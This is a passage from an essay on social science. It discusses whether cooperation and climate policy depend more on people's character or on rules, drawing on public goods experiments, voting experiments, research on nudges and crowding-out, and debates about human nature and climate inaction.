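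Yamagishi argued that people who want mutual cooperation but see that they cannot get it voluntarily will pay for a system that makes others contribute. His experiments with groups of four supported this. But the groups with the most to gain from enforcement may not want it, even when voting for it costs nothing.

### Uncooperative groups under strong rules

Eriksson and Strimling tested whether good rules can make a group of uncooperative people cooperate, and whether such a group would choose those rules for itself. In their experiment, 116 students in Sweden played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 10 tokens a round, and each token put in the pot paid half a token to every member of the group. After four rounds, the experimenters put the four lowest contributors in each session into one new group and the four highest into another, without telling them why. In those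 first four rounds, the low contributors had given 3.3 tokens on average and the high contributors 8.7.

A student might have given little only because his first group was full of free-riders. The experimenters checked for this by sorting the students again using only their first contribution, which they made before seeing what anyone else gave. On average, this changed the label of less than one low contributor per session.

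The ten low groups and ten high groups then played under rules modelled on Ostrom's field studies. The rules set a minimum contribution and a fine for giving less. A player could pay 1 token to check another player, chosen at random. Catching a cheat earned the player 3 tokens from the pot. The weak rules set a minimum of 1 token and a fine of 2, while the strong rules set a minimum of 9 and a fine of 10.

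Under the strong rules, a player who gives nothing instead of 9 tokens gains 4.5, because he would have got only half of the 9 back. If someone catches him, he loses 10 in the fine and 0.75 as his share of the reward. Cheating therefore loses him tokens on average once the chance of a check exceeds 4.5/10.75, or 42 per cent.

| Final round under each set of rules | Low groups gave | High groups gave | Low groups earned | High groups earned |
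|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1.95 | 5.52 | 11.95 | 15.52 |
| Weak rules | 1.90 | 3.88 | 11.45 | 13.58 |
| Rules that players voted on | 4.55 | 6.88 | 13.28 | 16.80 |
| Strong rules | 7.65 | 7.98 | 16.92 | 16.95 |

Under strong rules, the two kinds of group were almost indistinguishable. The low groups contributed four times as much as without rules, and their earnings rose by about 5 tokens a round, compared with 1.4 for the high groups. People whom an observer had correctly identified as uncooperative cooperated very well when the experimenters imposed the right rules.

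Even this success depended partly on the players' dispositions. If all the players had been selfish and calculating, they would have cheated 44 per cent of the time and checked each other 42 per cent of the time. In fact they cheated 14 per cent of the time and checked 56 per cent. Checking often lost money because there were so few cheats to catch, and Eriksson and Strimling suggest that some players checked anyway because they liked to see cheats punished.

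In another part of the experiment, the groups started with the weak rules and voted after every second round on whether to raise, lower or keep the minimum and the fine. The high groups raised the fine in almost every vote, from 2 tokens to an average of 7.4, while the low groups raised it only to 4.0. The high groups ended with the higher fine in nine of the ten sessions, and the tenth was a tie. Both kinds of group raised the minimum a good deal, to 7.2 tokens in the high groups and 6.0 in the low groups. The low groups were willing to demand large contributions but reluctant to punish people who did not make them.

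Selfishness does not explain these votes. If *A* is the minimum contribution and *F* the fine, selfish players who calculated correctly could each expect to earn:

10 + *A* × (1 − 1/(*F* + 0.75)) / 3

This rises with both *A* and *F*, so Kant's intelligent devils would have voted to raise both every time and built better rules than these students did. Eriksson and Strimling think that people dislike making their own habits punishable and fail to see how much they would gain if everyone's behaviour changed. They cite an Australian study in which tax evaders tended to favour lower taxes.

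The groups of low contributors might have voted differently after a few rounds under strong rules. The vote always came first, so they had never played under such rules when they turned down higher fines. In the experiments by Gürerk and colleagues, experience of sanctions changed many players' choices. The low contributors were only the least generous third of a group of Swedish students, so less cooperative people surely exist elsewhere.

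### Why there is no percentage for people and rules

It may be impossible to say how much of a group's success is due to its people and how much to its rules. The Swedish results show why. Members of low groups without rules gave 1.95 tokens, and members of high groups under strong rules gave 7.98. This gap of 6.03 tokens could be explained in either of two ways.

| Order of the changes | Due to people | Due to rules |
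|---|---|---|
| Replace the people, then add strong rules | 3.57 tokens (59%) | 2.46 tokens (41%) |
| Add strong rules, then replace the people | 0.33 tokens (5%) | 5.70 tokens (95%) |

Both rows use the same four measurements, and neither order is more correct. People matter a lot where there are no rules and hardly at all where the rules are strong, so their contribution depends on whether the accountant counts them before or after the rules.

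The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin also warned that when statisticians divide up the variation in a population, the result holds only for that population and its range of environments. Differences in character will seem unimportant in a study where every group has strong rules, but will seem to explain a great deal in a study where no group has any.

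Strong rules would raise contributions by 5.70 tokens in the low groups and 2.46 in the high groups, so a reformer needs to know which kind of group she has. Averaging the two rows attributes 32 per cent of the gap to people and 68 per cent to rules. This shares credit consistently, but it would mislead anyone deciding what to do, because it leaves out the difference between the groups. Percentages make sense when causes simply add up. If strong rules had raised contributions by 3 tokens in both kinds of group, the order would not have mattered.

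### Explaining a difference

Some questions about people and rules have clear answers if they specify a comparison. Philosophers call an explanation of why one thing happened *rather than another* a contrastive explanation. The question "Why did this village's canal fill with silt?" is vague because it could mean "Why did this canal fill with silt when the next village's did not?" or "Why does any village need rules to keep its canal clear?"

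Selfishness may explain why villages need rules. Darwin compared people with honeybees, whose sterile workers give up reproducing for the good of the hive. The workers still pass on their family's traits through relatives that reproduce. Farmers have their own children and fields to look after, so they need a rota where bees do not. All farmers share this selfishness, and it can explain why they differ from bees.

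A trait that both villages share cannot by itself explain why only one canal is clear, but it can be part of the explanation. Suppose everyone in both villages hates to work while others rest, but only one village requires all its farmers to dig on the same day, in sight of each other. The shared digging day explains the difference between the canals, and it matters because the farmers hate to work while others rest.

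The same reasoning applies to people who blame institutions. Players in Boston and Athens had the same option to punish, so that option alone cannot explain why they used it differently. The explanation must include something that differed between the two cities, such as the students' dispositions, their expectations of one another or the institutions they had grown up with. In Ethiopia, the share of conditional cooperators differed between groups, so it could help explain why some forests did better than others.

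## How explanations of behaviour change support for policies

Two farmers want their village's silted canal cleared. One thinks the village is full of selfish people, and the other thinks it needs a fixed digging day. When somebody proposes a digging day at the next meeting, the two farmers will probably vote differently.

The first farmer might say no for several reasons. He might expect the others to stay at home and see no point in turning up himself. He might assume they will dodge the new rule just as they dodged the old custom. Or he might think people need to become less selfish, and propose a sermon instead of a rule. Researchers have studied versions of all three, mostly in disputes over taxes and the climate.

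### Expecting others not to cooperate

Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Carbon Brief, a climate news website, reported that 69 per cent said they would. The researchers also asked people how many out of 100 others in their country would be willing, and the average guess was 43. In every country, the average guess was lower than the share who had said yes.

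Among conditional cooperators, guesses like these can be self-fulfilling. Suppose ten households beside a river would each pay to raise the bank if at least six others paid, but each guesses that only four would. Nobody pays, so each household sees nine neighbours who did not pay and concludes that even four was too high. All ten commit the fundamental attribution error by inferring unwillingness from behaviour that their low expectations produced. Andre and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen with climate change, where people see slow progress and conclude that others don't care.

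In the survey, each extra point in a person's guess went with a 0.46-point rise in the chance that the person was willing to pay. If guesses cause willingness, the averages fit this line:

willingness = 49 + 0.46 × average guess

Telling everybody the true figure of 69 per cent would then raise willingness to 81 per cent. The guesses would again be too low, and if people corrected them after each increase, willingness would settle at about 91 per cent. This calculation is optimistic, because people often assume that others are like themselves. Those who are willing to pay may guess high for that reason, and correcting people's guesses would then raise willingness much less.

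The researchers' method may also exaggerate the gap. People who don't know the answer tend to guess near 50, which would pull the average below 69 even if nobody were pessimistic. But guesses of 50 cannot pull an average down to 43. They also cannot explain why the average guess was too low in the 11 countries where half the people or fewer said yes, because they would push the average up there.

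A harder objection to answer is that saying yes in a survey commits no one to paying. Perhaps 69 per cent say they would pay but only 43 per cent would. In that case, people judge their neighbours accurately but think too well of themselves, as Sherman's students did when they predicted that they would refuse to write the essay. The answers do tell us something, since Americans who said yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said no. But donating during a survey is much easier than giving up 1 per cent of income every month for years, so the gap, though solid evidence of what people say, is weaker evidence of what they would do.

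Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, note that researchers working on other subjects have changed people's behaviour by correcting their beliefs about other people, but they are less hopeful about correcting beliefs about taxes. In a French survey after the Yellow Vest protests, people who opposed a carbon tax tended to believe that they would lose money, that the tax would hit the poor hardest and that it would not work.

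Low expectations of others can also increase support for rules. In two surveys, of 610 and 270 people, those who thought others were doing too little for the environment were more likely to support environmental policies. Yamagishi's argument about who will pay for enforcement predicts this. A woman who thinks nobody else will cut emissions by choice has a reason to vote for a carbon tax as well as to avoid spending her own money on voluntary cuts. But she will think the tax worthwhile only if she believes it will change what others do.

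### Voting as if behaviour were fixed

Many voters seem to underappreciate how policies change people's behaviour. In *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) let people choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a version of it with two taxes, a small one on cooperating and a larger one on defecting.

Suppose each player starts with 5 tokens, and cooperating costs a player 2 tokens and gives the other player 6. The reform taxes cooperating 1 token and defecting 4.

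| What happens | You earn in the dilemma | You earn with the taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Only you cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Only you defect | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The taxes lower the payoffs in every row, but they also make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Sensible players will therefore move from the bottom row of the dilemma, where they earn 5, to the top row of the taxed game, where they earn 8. Players who understand this should vote for the taxes out of self-interest alone.

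Now take a voter who knows that she would cooperate under the taxes but expects the other player to behave as before. She would pay 2 tokens to cooperate and 1 in tax, and get nothing back that she did not already have. However often she thinks people cooperate, the reform looks like a loss of 3 tokens. It looks like a gain only if she expects others to cooperate more often by at least a certain amount:

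increase in others' cooperation > (cost of cooperating + tax on cooperating) / benefit of one player's cooperation to the other

In this example the threshold is 3/6, so a voter will support the taxes only if she expects them to raise the other player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. If she expects a rise of 40 points, she will vote against the reform even though it would make her better off.

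Most people in the experiment preferred to stay in the dilemma. Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that voters demand bad policies because they underestimate how much a new policy changes other people's behaviour. The same mistake should also make voters overvalue reforms that provide an obvious benefit but give everyone an incentive to behave worse.

This resembles the fundamental attribution error, since the voter treats what others did under one set of rules as a fact about them. But she need not have any opinion of their characters. She may just expect them to keep acting as they did in the last five rounds. Edward Glaeser and Giacomo Ponzetto (2017) made the connection to character directly. In their theory, as Ghidoni and colleagues summarise it, voters who attribute too much of people's behaviour to innate traits end up with worse policies and worse politicians.

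Pessimistic voters might oppose the taxes for a reason other than their pessimism. A person who dislikes losing tokens could vote no first and then make a gloomy prediction to match. Ghidoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,104 participants that helps to separate these two explanations. They changed the reform so that a pessimist would also want it, rather than trying to correct voters' beliefs.

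Their alternative, which they call a priority policy, gives a prize to a player who cooperates alone and fines a player who defects alone. With the numbers above, no taxes, and a prize and fine of 4 tokens each, a lone cooperator earns 7 instead of 3, and a lone defector earns 7 instead of 11. A voter who is sure the other player will always defect can expect 7 tokens by cooperating under this reform and 5 without it, so she votes yes. If everyone reasons this way, everyone cooperates and earns 9, and nobody receives the prize or pays the fine.

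The participants played five rounds of the dilemma and then voted. The experimenters never used words such as "tax" or "punishment". Only 27.5 per cent voted for the taxes. Support rose to 41.7 per cent when the reform combined taxes with priority, and to 70 per cent when it used priority alone. Most of the increase came from participants with mistaken beliefs about what others would do, which is consistent with those beliefs driving the votes.

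The test is imperfect because priority without taxes is also a better deal, as cooperating players keep all 9 tokens. Many supporters of the dilemma also overestimated how often people cooperate in it. The existing game therefore looked quite good to them, and only the reform without taxes offered enough to make them switch.

Some countries already move registered organ donors up the transplant waiting list. People who doubt that anyone else will register have even more reason to register themselves. If everyone registers, the advantage disappears and more organs are available to everyone.

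Where the reform included taxes, experience made participants less likely to choose the dilemma when they voted again after five more rounds. This supports the suspicion that the low contributors in Sweden might have voted for higher fines after playing under them.

Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2024), in *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, studied who votes for the better game. Ghidoni and colleagues report that support rose with a voter's own cognitive ability and with her opinion of others' ability to understand the reform and adjust to it. A voter can therefore work out the incentives correctly and still vote no because she thinks the others are too slow to notice them. It seems that Kant's intelligent devils would also need to believe that the other devils were intelligent.

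Outside the laboratory, people have better reasons to reject a reform that would make their country richer overall. They may not know whether they would gain from it, or they may take another group's enthusiasm as a warning that they would lose. The experiments exclude both reasons by giving every player the same payoffs. They show that voters can make this mistake even in a game simple enough to fit in a four-row table, but a referendum that rejects a carbon tax is not in itself evidence of it.

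### Individual and system frames

A voter who doubts that rules change behaviour may still want to act, which leaves trying to change people one at a time. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argued that their own profession had chosen this approach too often. Both had spent about two decades looking for ways to help people eat better, save more and use less energy. They call this approach the i-frame, or individual frame, because it treats a social problem as a matter of personal behaviour, whereas the s-frame, or system frame, treats it as a matter of rules and institutions.

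Chater and Loewenstein's usual example of an individual remedy is the nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose any option. Employers nudge workers by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out, and electricity companies nudge customers by printing their neighbours' energy use on the bill. A law that makes employers pay into pensions is a system remedy. *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein's reply to critics, says that individual remedies help people play a game better, while system remedies change its rules.

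The same measure can be a nudge for some people and an enforceable rule for others. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops only nudges smokers, who can still ask for a packet, but shopkeepers face a penalty if they break it.

Behavioural scientists have often explained obesity and low savings by present bias, the preference for what is near that Hume described. But Chater and Loewenstein know of no evidence that present bias varies between countries or decades in a way that would explain differences in obesity. People who migrate often take on the obesity levels of the place they move to. Few would credit greater patience for the improvement in Australia's retirement savings, which were once lower than those of the United States. Australia now does far better, after it made employers and workers contribute and stopped people from withdrawing the money early.

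That is good evidence about differences, though migrants are not a random sample. But present bias is still relevant. As Chater and Loewenstein say, a food company that sells sugar to people who find it hard to resist profits from a human weakness. They want behavioural scientists to use their knowledge of such weaknesses to design better taxes and regulations.

They also fear that individual remedies reduce support for rules. Among their five reasons are that people find it hard to see a problem in two ways at once, and that they treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so that giving more to the individual leaves less for the system. Another is that someone who has taken one action against a danger feels less afraid and loses interest in taking others. The psychologist Elke Weber found that American farmers who had adapted to climate change were less keen on government climate policy. They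 also cite experiments that directly test whether individual remedies reduce support for rules.

The fourth is the fundamental attribution error. Chater and Loewenstein argue that it may give "a tailwind of human psychology" to a company that blames its customers to avoid regulation. BP's promotion of the personal carbon footprint is their leading example.

The error could plausibly influence which policies people support, but the evidence for this is indirect. The classic experiments tested what people infer about one person from a single essay or quiz, whereas a voter thinking about obesity is explaining a trend among millions. Malle's review also cast doubt on whether people generally prefer to explain behaviour by character. A proper test of the argument would measure how strongly people make the error and whether those more prone to it are more likely to prefer individual remedies. The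 experiments that Chater and Loewenstein cite did not do this, and at least one of them points to a different cause.

To their credit, they apply the same standard to their opponents. They don't attribute corporate lobbying to executives' greed, because the rules executives work under practically require them to promote their companies' interests.

### How much nudges achieve

Nudges can distract people from regulation, which matters because their effects tend to be small. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, the government teams that test such measures. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

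Selective publication explains about 70 per cent of the difference. Suppose 26 per cent of people would join a scheme anyway, and a researcher sends 200 of them an ordinary letter and 200 an improved one. With so few people, the result will be statistically significant by the usual test only if the improved letter appears to raise enrolment by at least about 8.6 percentage points. If its true effect is 1.4 points, most such trials will find no significant effect and go unpublished. The few that are published will be those in which chance made the effect look at least six times as large as it is. Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudge that the two groups tested.

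A gain of 1.4 percentage points is still an 8 per cent increase, since only about 17.5 per cent of people would have acted without the nudge. If a government was going to send a million letters anyway, rewording them could get 14,000 more people to act for very little money. The economist Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioural economics, added that researchers can test only what officials permit, so the trials may understate what bolder nudges could do. Chater and Loewenstein replied that the same officials decide which policies a government adopts.

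Even a nudge that works on nearly everyone may do little for the group. In a Swiss trial, suppliers put customers on a more expensive green electricity tariff unless they opted out, and over 85 per cent of individuals were still on it years later. Chater and Loewenstein doubt that this cut emissions much. The suppliers already had a certain amount of green electricity, and the new tariff changed who paid for it. Each customer could correctly say that his own electricity had become greener, but concluding from this that the country's electricity had become greener would be a fallacy of composition. That conclusion also needs the premise that higher demand leads somebody to build more wind turbines.

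### Do individual remedies reduce support for rules?

For years, people on both sides argued about this without data. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recalled that Thaler had dismissed the worry because the only reference for it was a newspaper article that Loewenstein had co-written. They thought the complaint was fair and designed six experiments.

In one study, participants said whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some could choose only between the tax and nothing. Others could choose the tax, a nudge that put households on a green energy plan by default, both, or neither.

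| Who answered, and what the nudge was | Support for the tax alone | Support when the nudge was also available |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, green nudge | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| Third experiment, green nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Third experiment, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |

Each of the two drops in the repeat was small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. The last row matters most because the pension nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax, as it would have if people simply disliked adopting two policies at once.

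Experts were no more resistant to this effect. Hagmann and colleagues asked graduates of a public policy school about the same policies. Over half of these graduates had influenced policy in their jobs. Support for the tax was 76 per cent when they were asked about it first, but 59 per cent when they were asked about the nudge first.

In most of the experiments, people rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, though the tax would cut emissions far more. If two remedies seem to work equally well, it makes sense to pick the cheaper one. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax, which had fallen from 70 to 60 per cent in that experiment, rose to 72 per cent, while support for the nudge hardly changed. On this evidence, crowding-out comes from a factual mistake about policies that a sentence or two can correct, and explaining it doesn't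 require assuming that people misjudge anyone's character.

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), by the political scientist Seth Werfel, examined how people's own efforts to save energy affect their support for climate policy. Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and asked half of them to mark on a checklist the energy-saving actions they had taken. According to *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017), those who got the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They also rated individual action as more important than government action.

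The checklist only reminded people of what they had already done to save energy, and Werfel thinks this left them feeling that they had done enough. A list with only one very easy action had no effect. But people who ticked a box to agree that recycling was important were 15 per cent less likely to support the tax, and the drop was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel warned against applying the result to committed campaigners.

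Other researchers have found a much smaller effect. Maki and colleagues (2019) combined earlier studies of how one environmental action affects others. According to Chater and Loewenstein, they found that acting once made people more likely to intend further action, but slightly reduced further action and support for policy. *Moderating spillover*, by Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. It reduced support only when the researchers described the policy as putting costs on individuals instead of industry. Weber, the psychologist who had found the effect among farmers, was unlikely to be biased against it.

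A later test in New Zealand found the opposite result again. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) looked at climate policy for farming. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, 1,846 owners of small rural properties took part, and some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Those who read it were less supportive of climate policy. The effect on support for policies to protect wildlife was weaker.

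These results conflict less than they seem to. The carbon tax in the American experiments and the petrol prices in the New Zealand survey would have cost the respondents money, and Sparkman and colleagues also found harm under that condition. People who are looking for a reason not to pay may be glad to hear that they have already done their part or that a painless alternative exists, but they don't need a reason when somebody else pays. If this is right, crowding-out is a real danger for carbon taxes but a minor one for rules on power stations. All the respondents gave their opinions in the same questionnaire that prompted them, and the effect may not last until polling day.

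Two newer experiments by Hagmann and colleagues (2023) found that the solutions people read about affected whom they held responsible for a problem. Participants read about either individual or system-level solutions to climate change, obesity or low retirement savings. Those who read about individual solutions were more likely to say afterwards that individuals were responsible for the problem, and to choose charities that educate people over charities that lobby for new laws.

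In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) advises campaigners to present each action as a step towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. Someone who sees insulating their loft as a first step has less reason to think that nothing more is needed.

### Were nudges meant to replace regulation?

Chater and Loewenstein's article drew more than 30 commentaries. One of the most critical came from Michael Hallsworth of the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the British government's nudge unit. He denied that the aim was ever to replace regulation. A 2010 British government document that shaped the team said that behavioural science should complement and improve the usual tools of policy. Hallsworth recalled showing officials, in work on obesity, that people eat in response to what is around them and that telling them to exercise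 would achieve little. In his experience, behavioural scientists had been arguing against the individual frame.

Chater and Loewenstein had quoted David Cameron, who founded the unit as prime minister. In a talk the year before he took office, he said behavioural economics could change people's behaviour in a way that "all the bullying and all the information" from a government could not. Hallsworth's document and Cameron's talk are compatible, because the staff of a unit can see their work as an addition to regulation while the politician who funds it hopes to avoid regulating.

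In their reply, Chater and Loewenstein agreed that governments need both kinds of policy, and regretted not having made this clearer. They now blame scientists who oversell nudges less than policy makers who "overbought" them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with Thaler and worked in the White House, said that he had never seen a nudge displace a stronger policy. Chater and Loewenstein answered that other senior officials had told them of such cases. Both claims rest on people's recollections, and a list of regulations that governments dropped after adopting a nudge would be better evidence. Sunstein also said that the enthusiasm of behavioural scientists would not make a list of 100 reasons why climate reform had stalled, and Chater and Loewenstein accepted that it was not among the most important.

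Their argument about research is stronger. A scientist who spends a year rewording letters cannot spend that year working on pension law. The prestige of randomised trials makes letters more attractive to study, because an official can send different letters to different people but usually cannot give them different tax systems. Institutions can sometimes be tested this way, however. In the trials of community monitoring in six countries, researchers randomly assigned a new institution to whole communities.

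Their account of why problems persist is more open to challenge. They contrast a "good faith" view, in which everyone wants a solution but nobody can find one, with a "conflictual" view, in which the solution is well known but powerful interests block it. They favour the second, with tobacco as the clearest case. But in the experiments by Dal Bó and by Ghidoni and their colleagues, most voters rejected taxes from which everyone stood to gain, even though there were no lobbyists. Blaming every failed reform on vested interests is a guess about the system, and it needs as much checking as a guess about character. Companies can also lobby ministers while encouraging mistakes that voters were already inclined to make.

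The philosophers Alex Madva, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly objected to choosing between the frames. In their commentary, they argued that changing individuals and changing systems each require the other. The low contributors in Sweden illustrate this dependence in both directions, since they cooperated under strong rules but would not vote for heavy fines themselves. A reformer who could not impose the rules would first have had to change how some individuals voted.

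Chater and Loewenstein can accept this, since they too want their field to study how to build public support for reform. In 2025 they published a research agenda for system-level policy with Daniel Connolly. The remaining dispute is over where to direct additional money and time, and answering "both" does not settle it. Sometimes a rule can start to build support without much prior persuasion. After England introduced a charge for plastic bags, Thomas and colleagues (2019) found that shoppers changed their habits and then became more willing to support other charges on plastic waste.

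## Is climate inaction due to human nature?

Many writers have concluded from the slow progress on climate change that human beings are not built to solve it. One of them is the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who reviewed the research on correspondence bias with Malone in 1995. In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a blog post that reprints his essay for the *Los Angeles Times*, he argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that come from people with intentions, offend our moral sense, are immediate and arise suddenly. In his view, terrorism has all four features and global warming has none, because no one intends it, it breaks no moral rule that any society holds about the air, it lies mostly in the future and it arrives too gradually for people to notice.

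Gilbert called the brain's ability to avoid distant dangers one of its "most stunning innovations" and credited it with dental floss and retirement savings. But he thought this ability was still in an early stage of development, and he left open whether people could learn to apply it to climate change.

In *The Dragons of Inaction*, the psychologist Robert Gifford (2011) asked what holds back people who could reasonably do more about climate change. He set aside those who could not, such as people too poor to buy solar panels. He listed 29 psychological barriers in seven families, including mistrust of experts, token gestures and an "ancient brain" that evolved to deal with immediate dangers. He wrote that the ancient brain can deal with climate change, "but doing so does not come easily."

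Many of Gifford's dragons are not part of human nature. Some are political ideologies, and one is money already spent on things like cars. Another is the belief that one person's actions make no difference to a global problem. Gifford lists this belief under "limited cognition", even though he cites Olson as its source, but it is usually close to the truth. A household that thinks it cannot change the climate by turning down its heating is correct, and calling this flawed thinking comes close to the fundamental attribution error.

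In *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, the novelist Jonathan Franzen (2019) predicted that the world would not keep warming below two degrees. He argued that doing so would require every major polluting country to shut down much of its energy and transport infrastructure, spend vast sums without wasting them, and get overwhelming numbers of people to accept high taxes and a different way of life. He did not see "human nature fundamentally changing anytime soon". He still wanted to cut emissions, because half measures would delay the worst effects and because he thought needless pollution was wrong even if stopping it achieved nothing. As The Nation pointed out, his forecast also depended on "political reality".

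Franzen added that people would have to think every day about death instead of breakfast. This is the fallacy of composition in reverse, because it assumes that a far-sighted society must consist of far-sighted people. A carbon tax can lead drivers to choose smaller cars even if they never think about the distant future. Franzen's better point is that voters must first accept the tax.

### Four objections

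In *Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change*, Atkinson and Jacquet (2021) collected 13 press articles that made this kind of claim and at least 25 psychological barriers that researchers had proposed. They raised four objections.

People differ widely in how seriously they take climate change. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 90 per cent of Greeks and 86 per cent of South Koreans called it a major threat, compared with 59 per cent of Americans and 38 per cent of Israelis. More Americans named the terrorist group ISIS (62 per cent), as Gilbert might have predicted, but climate change came top in most of the countries surveyed. In 2015, 68 per cent of Democrats in the United States thought climate change was very serious, but only 20 per cent of Republicans did.

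Atkinson and Jacquet also argued that lists of barriers make poor guides to policy. If people ignore distant threats, describing local damage should move them. Some studies found that people who felt climate change was close were more willing to act, while others found no relationship or the opposite. The same trait can also encourage or discourage action. Gifford describes a study in which homeowners learned their neighbours' average energy use and moved towards that figure. Heavy users cut back, but thrifty ones used more unless they were praised.

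Their other two objections are about the claim's effects. They argued that it shifts attention from companies and governments to households, although a review of attempts to change energy use at home found average gains of only 1 to 3 per cent. They also feared that it excuses inaction. In experiments on stereotyping, people who learned that it was common went on to do it more, and headlines calling everyone a climate idiot might similarly make apathy seem normal.

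That last argument relies on an analogy, and even a harmful claim may be true. *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action* (2025), an article by researchers in Brazil, Finland and Norway, says this part of Atkinson and Jacquet's case commits the moralistic fallacy of rejecting a factual claim because it is morally unwelcome. It also accuses them of cherry-picking quotations. The second charge is partly fair, since they quoted Gifford on the ancient brain but left out his next sentence, which says the brain can cope. But they acknowledged that few social scientists think the barriers are insurmountable, and that many researchers say the barriers can be overcome.

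### What differences between countries can show

People can differ in how much climate change concerns them and still share a psychological limit. Suppose everyone gives a harm 50 years away one tenth of the weight of the same harm today, and calls anything that weighs more than 50 units a major threat. Someone who expects climate change to do 1,000 units of damage in 50 years will weigh it as 100 and call it a major threat, while someone who expects 300 units will weigh it as 30 and will not. They disagree because they expect different amounts of damage, even though they are equally short-sighted.

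Their short-sightedness may explain why both would do more about a flood due next week, but it cannot explain why they disagree. Researchers have to measure such a limit directly to find out whether people share it. Gifford reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in 18 countries. In 15 of the countries, people believed environmental conditions were worse elsewhere than where they lived. Researchers have found the same belief among English villagers who live a few kilometres apart, so the bias is probably widespread, though it did not appear in the other three countries.

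In the same survey, respondents in virtually every country expected the environment to get worse over the next 25 years, which is some evidence against the view that people ignore the future. But people who expect harm may still be unwilling to pay to prevent it. A person can call warming a major threat in a survey and then vote against a fuel tax, so Atkinson and Jacquet's figures are only weak evidence against Gilbert, who had asked why the American government spent billions on terrorism and almost nothing on warming.

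The figures show that no limit shared by all people determines what they think about the climate. The gap of 48 percentage points between America's two parties is nearly as wide as the gap between Greece and Israel, although the questions differed. Gifford would probably agree, having written in *Dragons, mules, and honeybees* (2013) that policy makers need to learn which barriers hold back which sorts of people.

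### Destroyers or guardians?

The 2025 article argues against the gloomy picture of human nature. It also argues against the flattering picture that some people adopt instead, in which people live in harmony with their surroundings until modern society corrupts them.

Some evidence supports the flattering picture of indigenous peoples as conservationists. Their territories contain at least 36 per cent of the world's remaining preserved forests. But Piro hunters in the Peruvian Amazon choose the largest short-term catch, even when the animals are vulnerable to local extinction. The biologist Bobbi Low compared 186 societies and found that those with little impact on nature tended to have few people, simple tools and no markets. Reverence for nature was widespread but had no significant association with how well a society's environment fared. Some societies may therefore do little damage because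 they lack the means to do more, whatever their beliefs.

According to the article, both pictures rest on the fundamental attribution error, because they treat sustainable or destructive behaviour as a trait when it results from people's circumstances. The article also warns against the fallacy of composition, since a group can conserve its game even if its individual members don't hold back when hunting. For the same reason, protecting the planet may not require people to care about it. Low and the science writer Matt Ridley argued in 1993 for measures that reward self-interest, such as fishing quotas that owners can sell.

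The article goes too far, however, when it denies that human nature inclines people to overuse resources "in any degree". It also says that foragers often take short-term gains when they get the chance, "as all humans do". If so, people are disposed to overuse whatever is valuable, unguarded and easy to take. Whether they act on that disposition depends on the situation, but a designer of fishing rules would be unwise to ignore it.

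### The "Losing Earth" dispute

On 1 August 2018, *The New York Times Magazine* devoted an entire issue to one article, Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth* (2018). It told how a small group of American scientists, officials and campaigners tried to stop climate change between 1979 and 1989.

The New York Review of Books summarised the events when Rich turned the article into a book. In 1979, the campaigner Rafe Pomerance came across a warning about coal in a government report and began to alert officials. In October 1980, about two dozen experts met at a hotel in Florida to help draft climate legislation. They agreed that the problem was severe and that emissions had to fall, and even the man from Exxon accepted this. But they hesitated when they had to commit to specific measures, and by the third day they were debating whether changes in the climate were "highly likely" to occur or would "almost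 surely" occur. In November 1989, environment ministers met in the Netherlands to prepare a treaty, and the American delegation forced them to drop hard limits.

Rich concluded that nothing had stood in the way "except ourselves." The Pump Handle, a public health blog, noted that his epilogue dealt mainly with the human tendency to give present threats more weight than future ones. He wrote that human beings, whether acting as individuals or through democracies, industries and global organisations, are "incapable of sacrificing present convenience" to spare future generations.

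Rich reached this conclusion by elimination. He looked for the obstacles that people blame today, such as scientific doubt, party politics and the oil industry's propaganda, found them weak or absent, and decided that the remaining obstacle was people. This reasoning works only if his list was complete, but the list left out the collective action problem. At the time of the Florida meeting, the United States, China and the Soviet Union were all increasing coal production. A country that cut back alone would have borne the whole cost and shared the benefit with everyone else.

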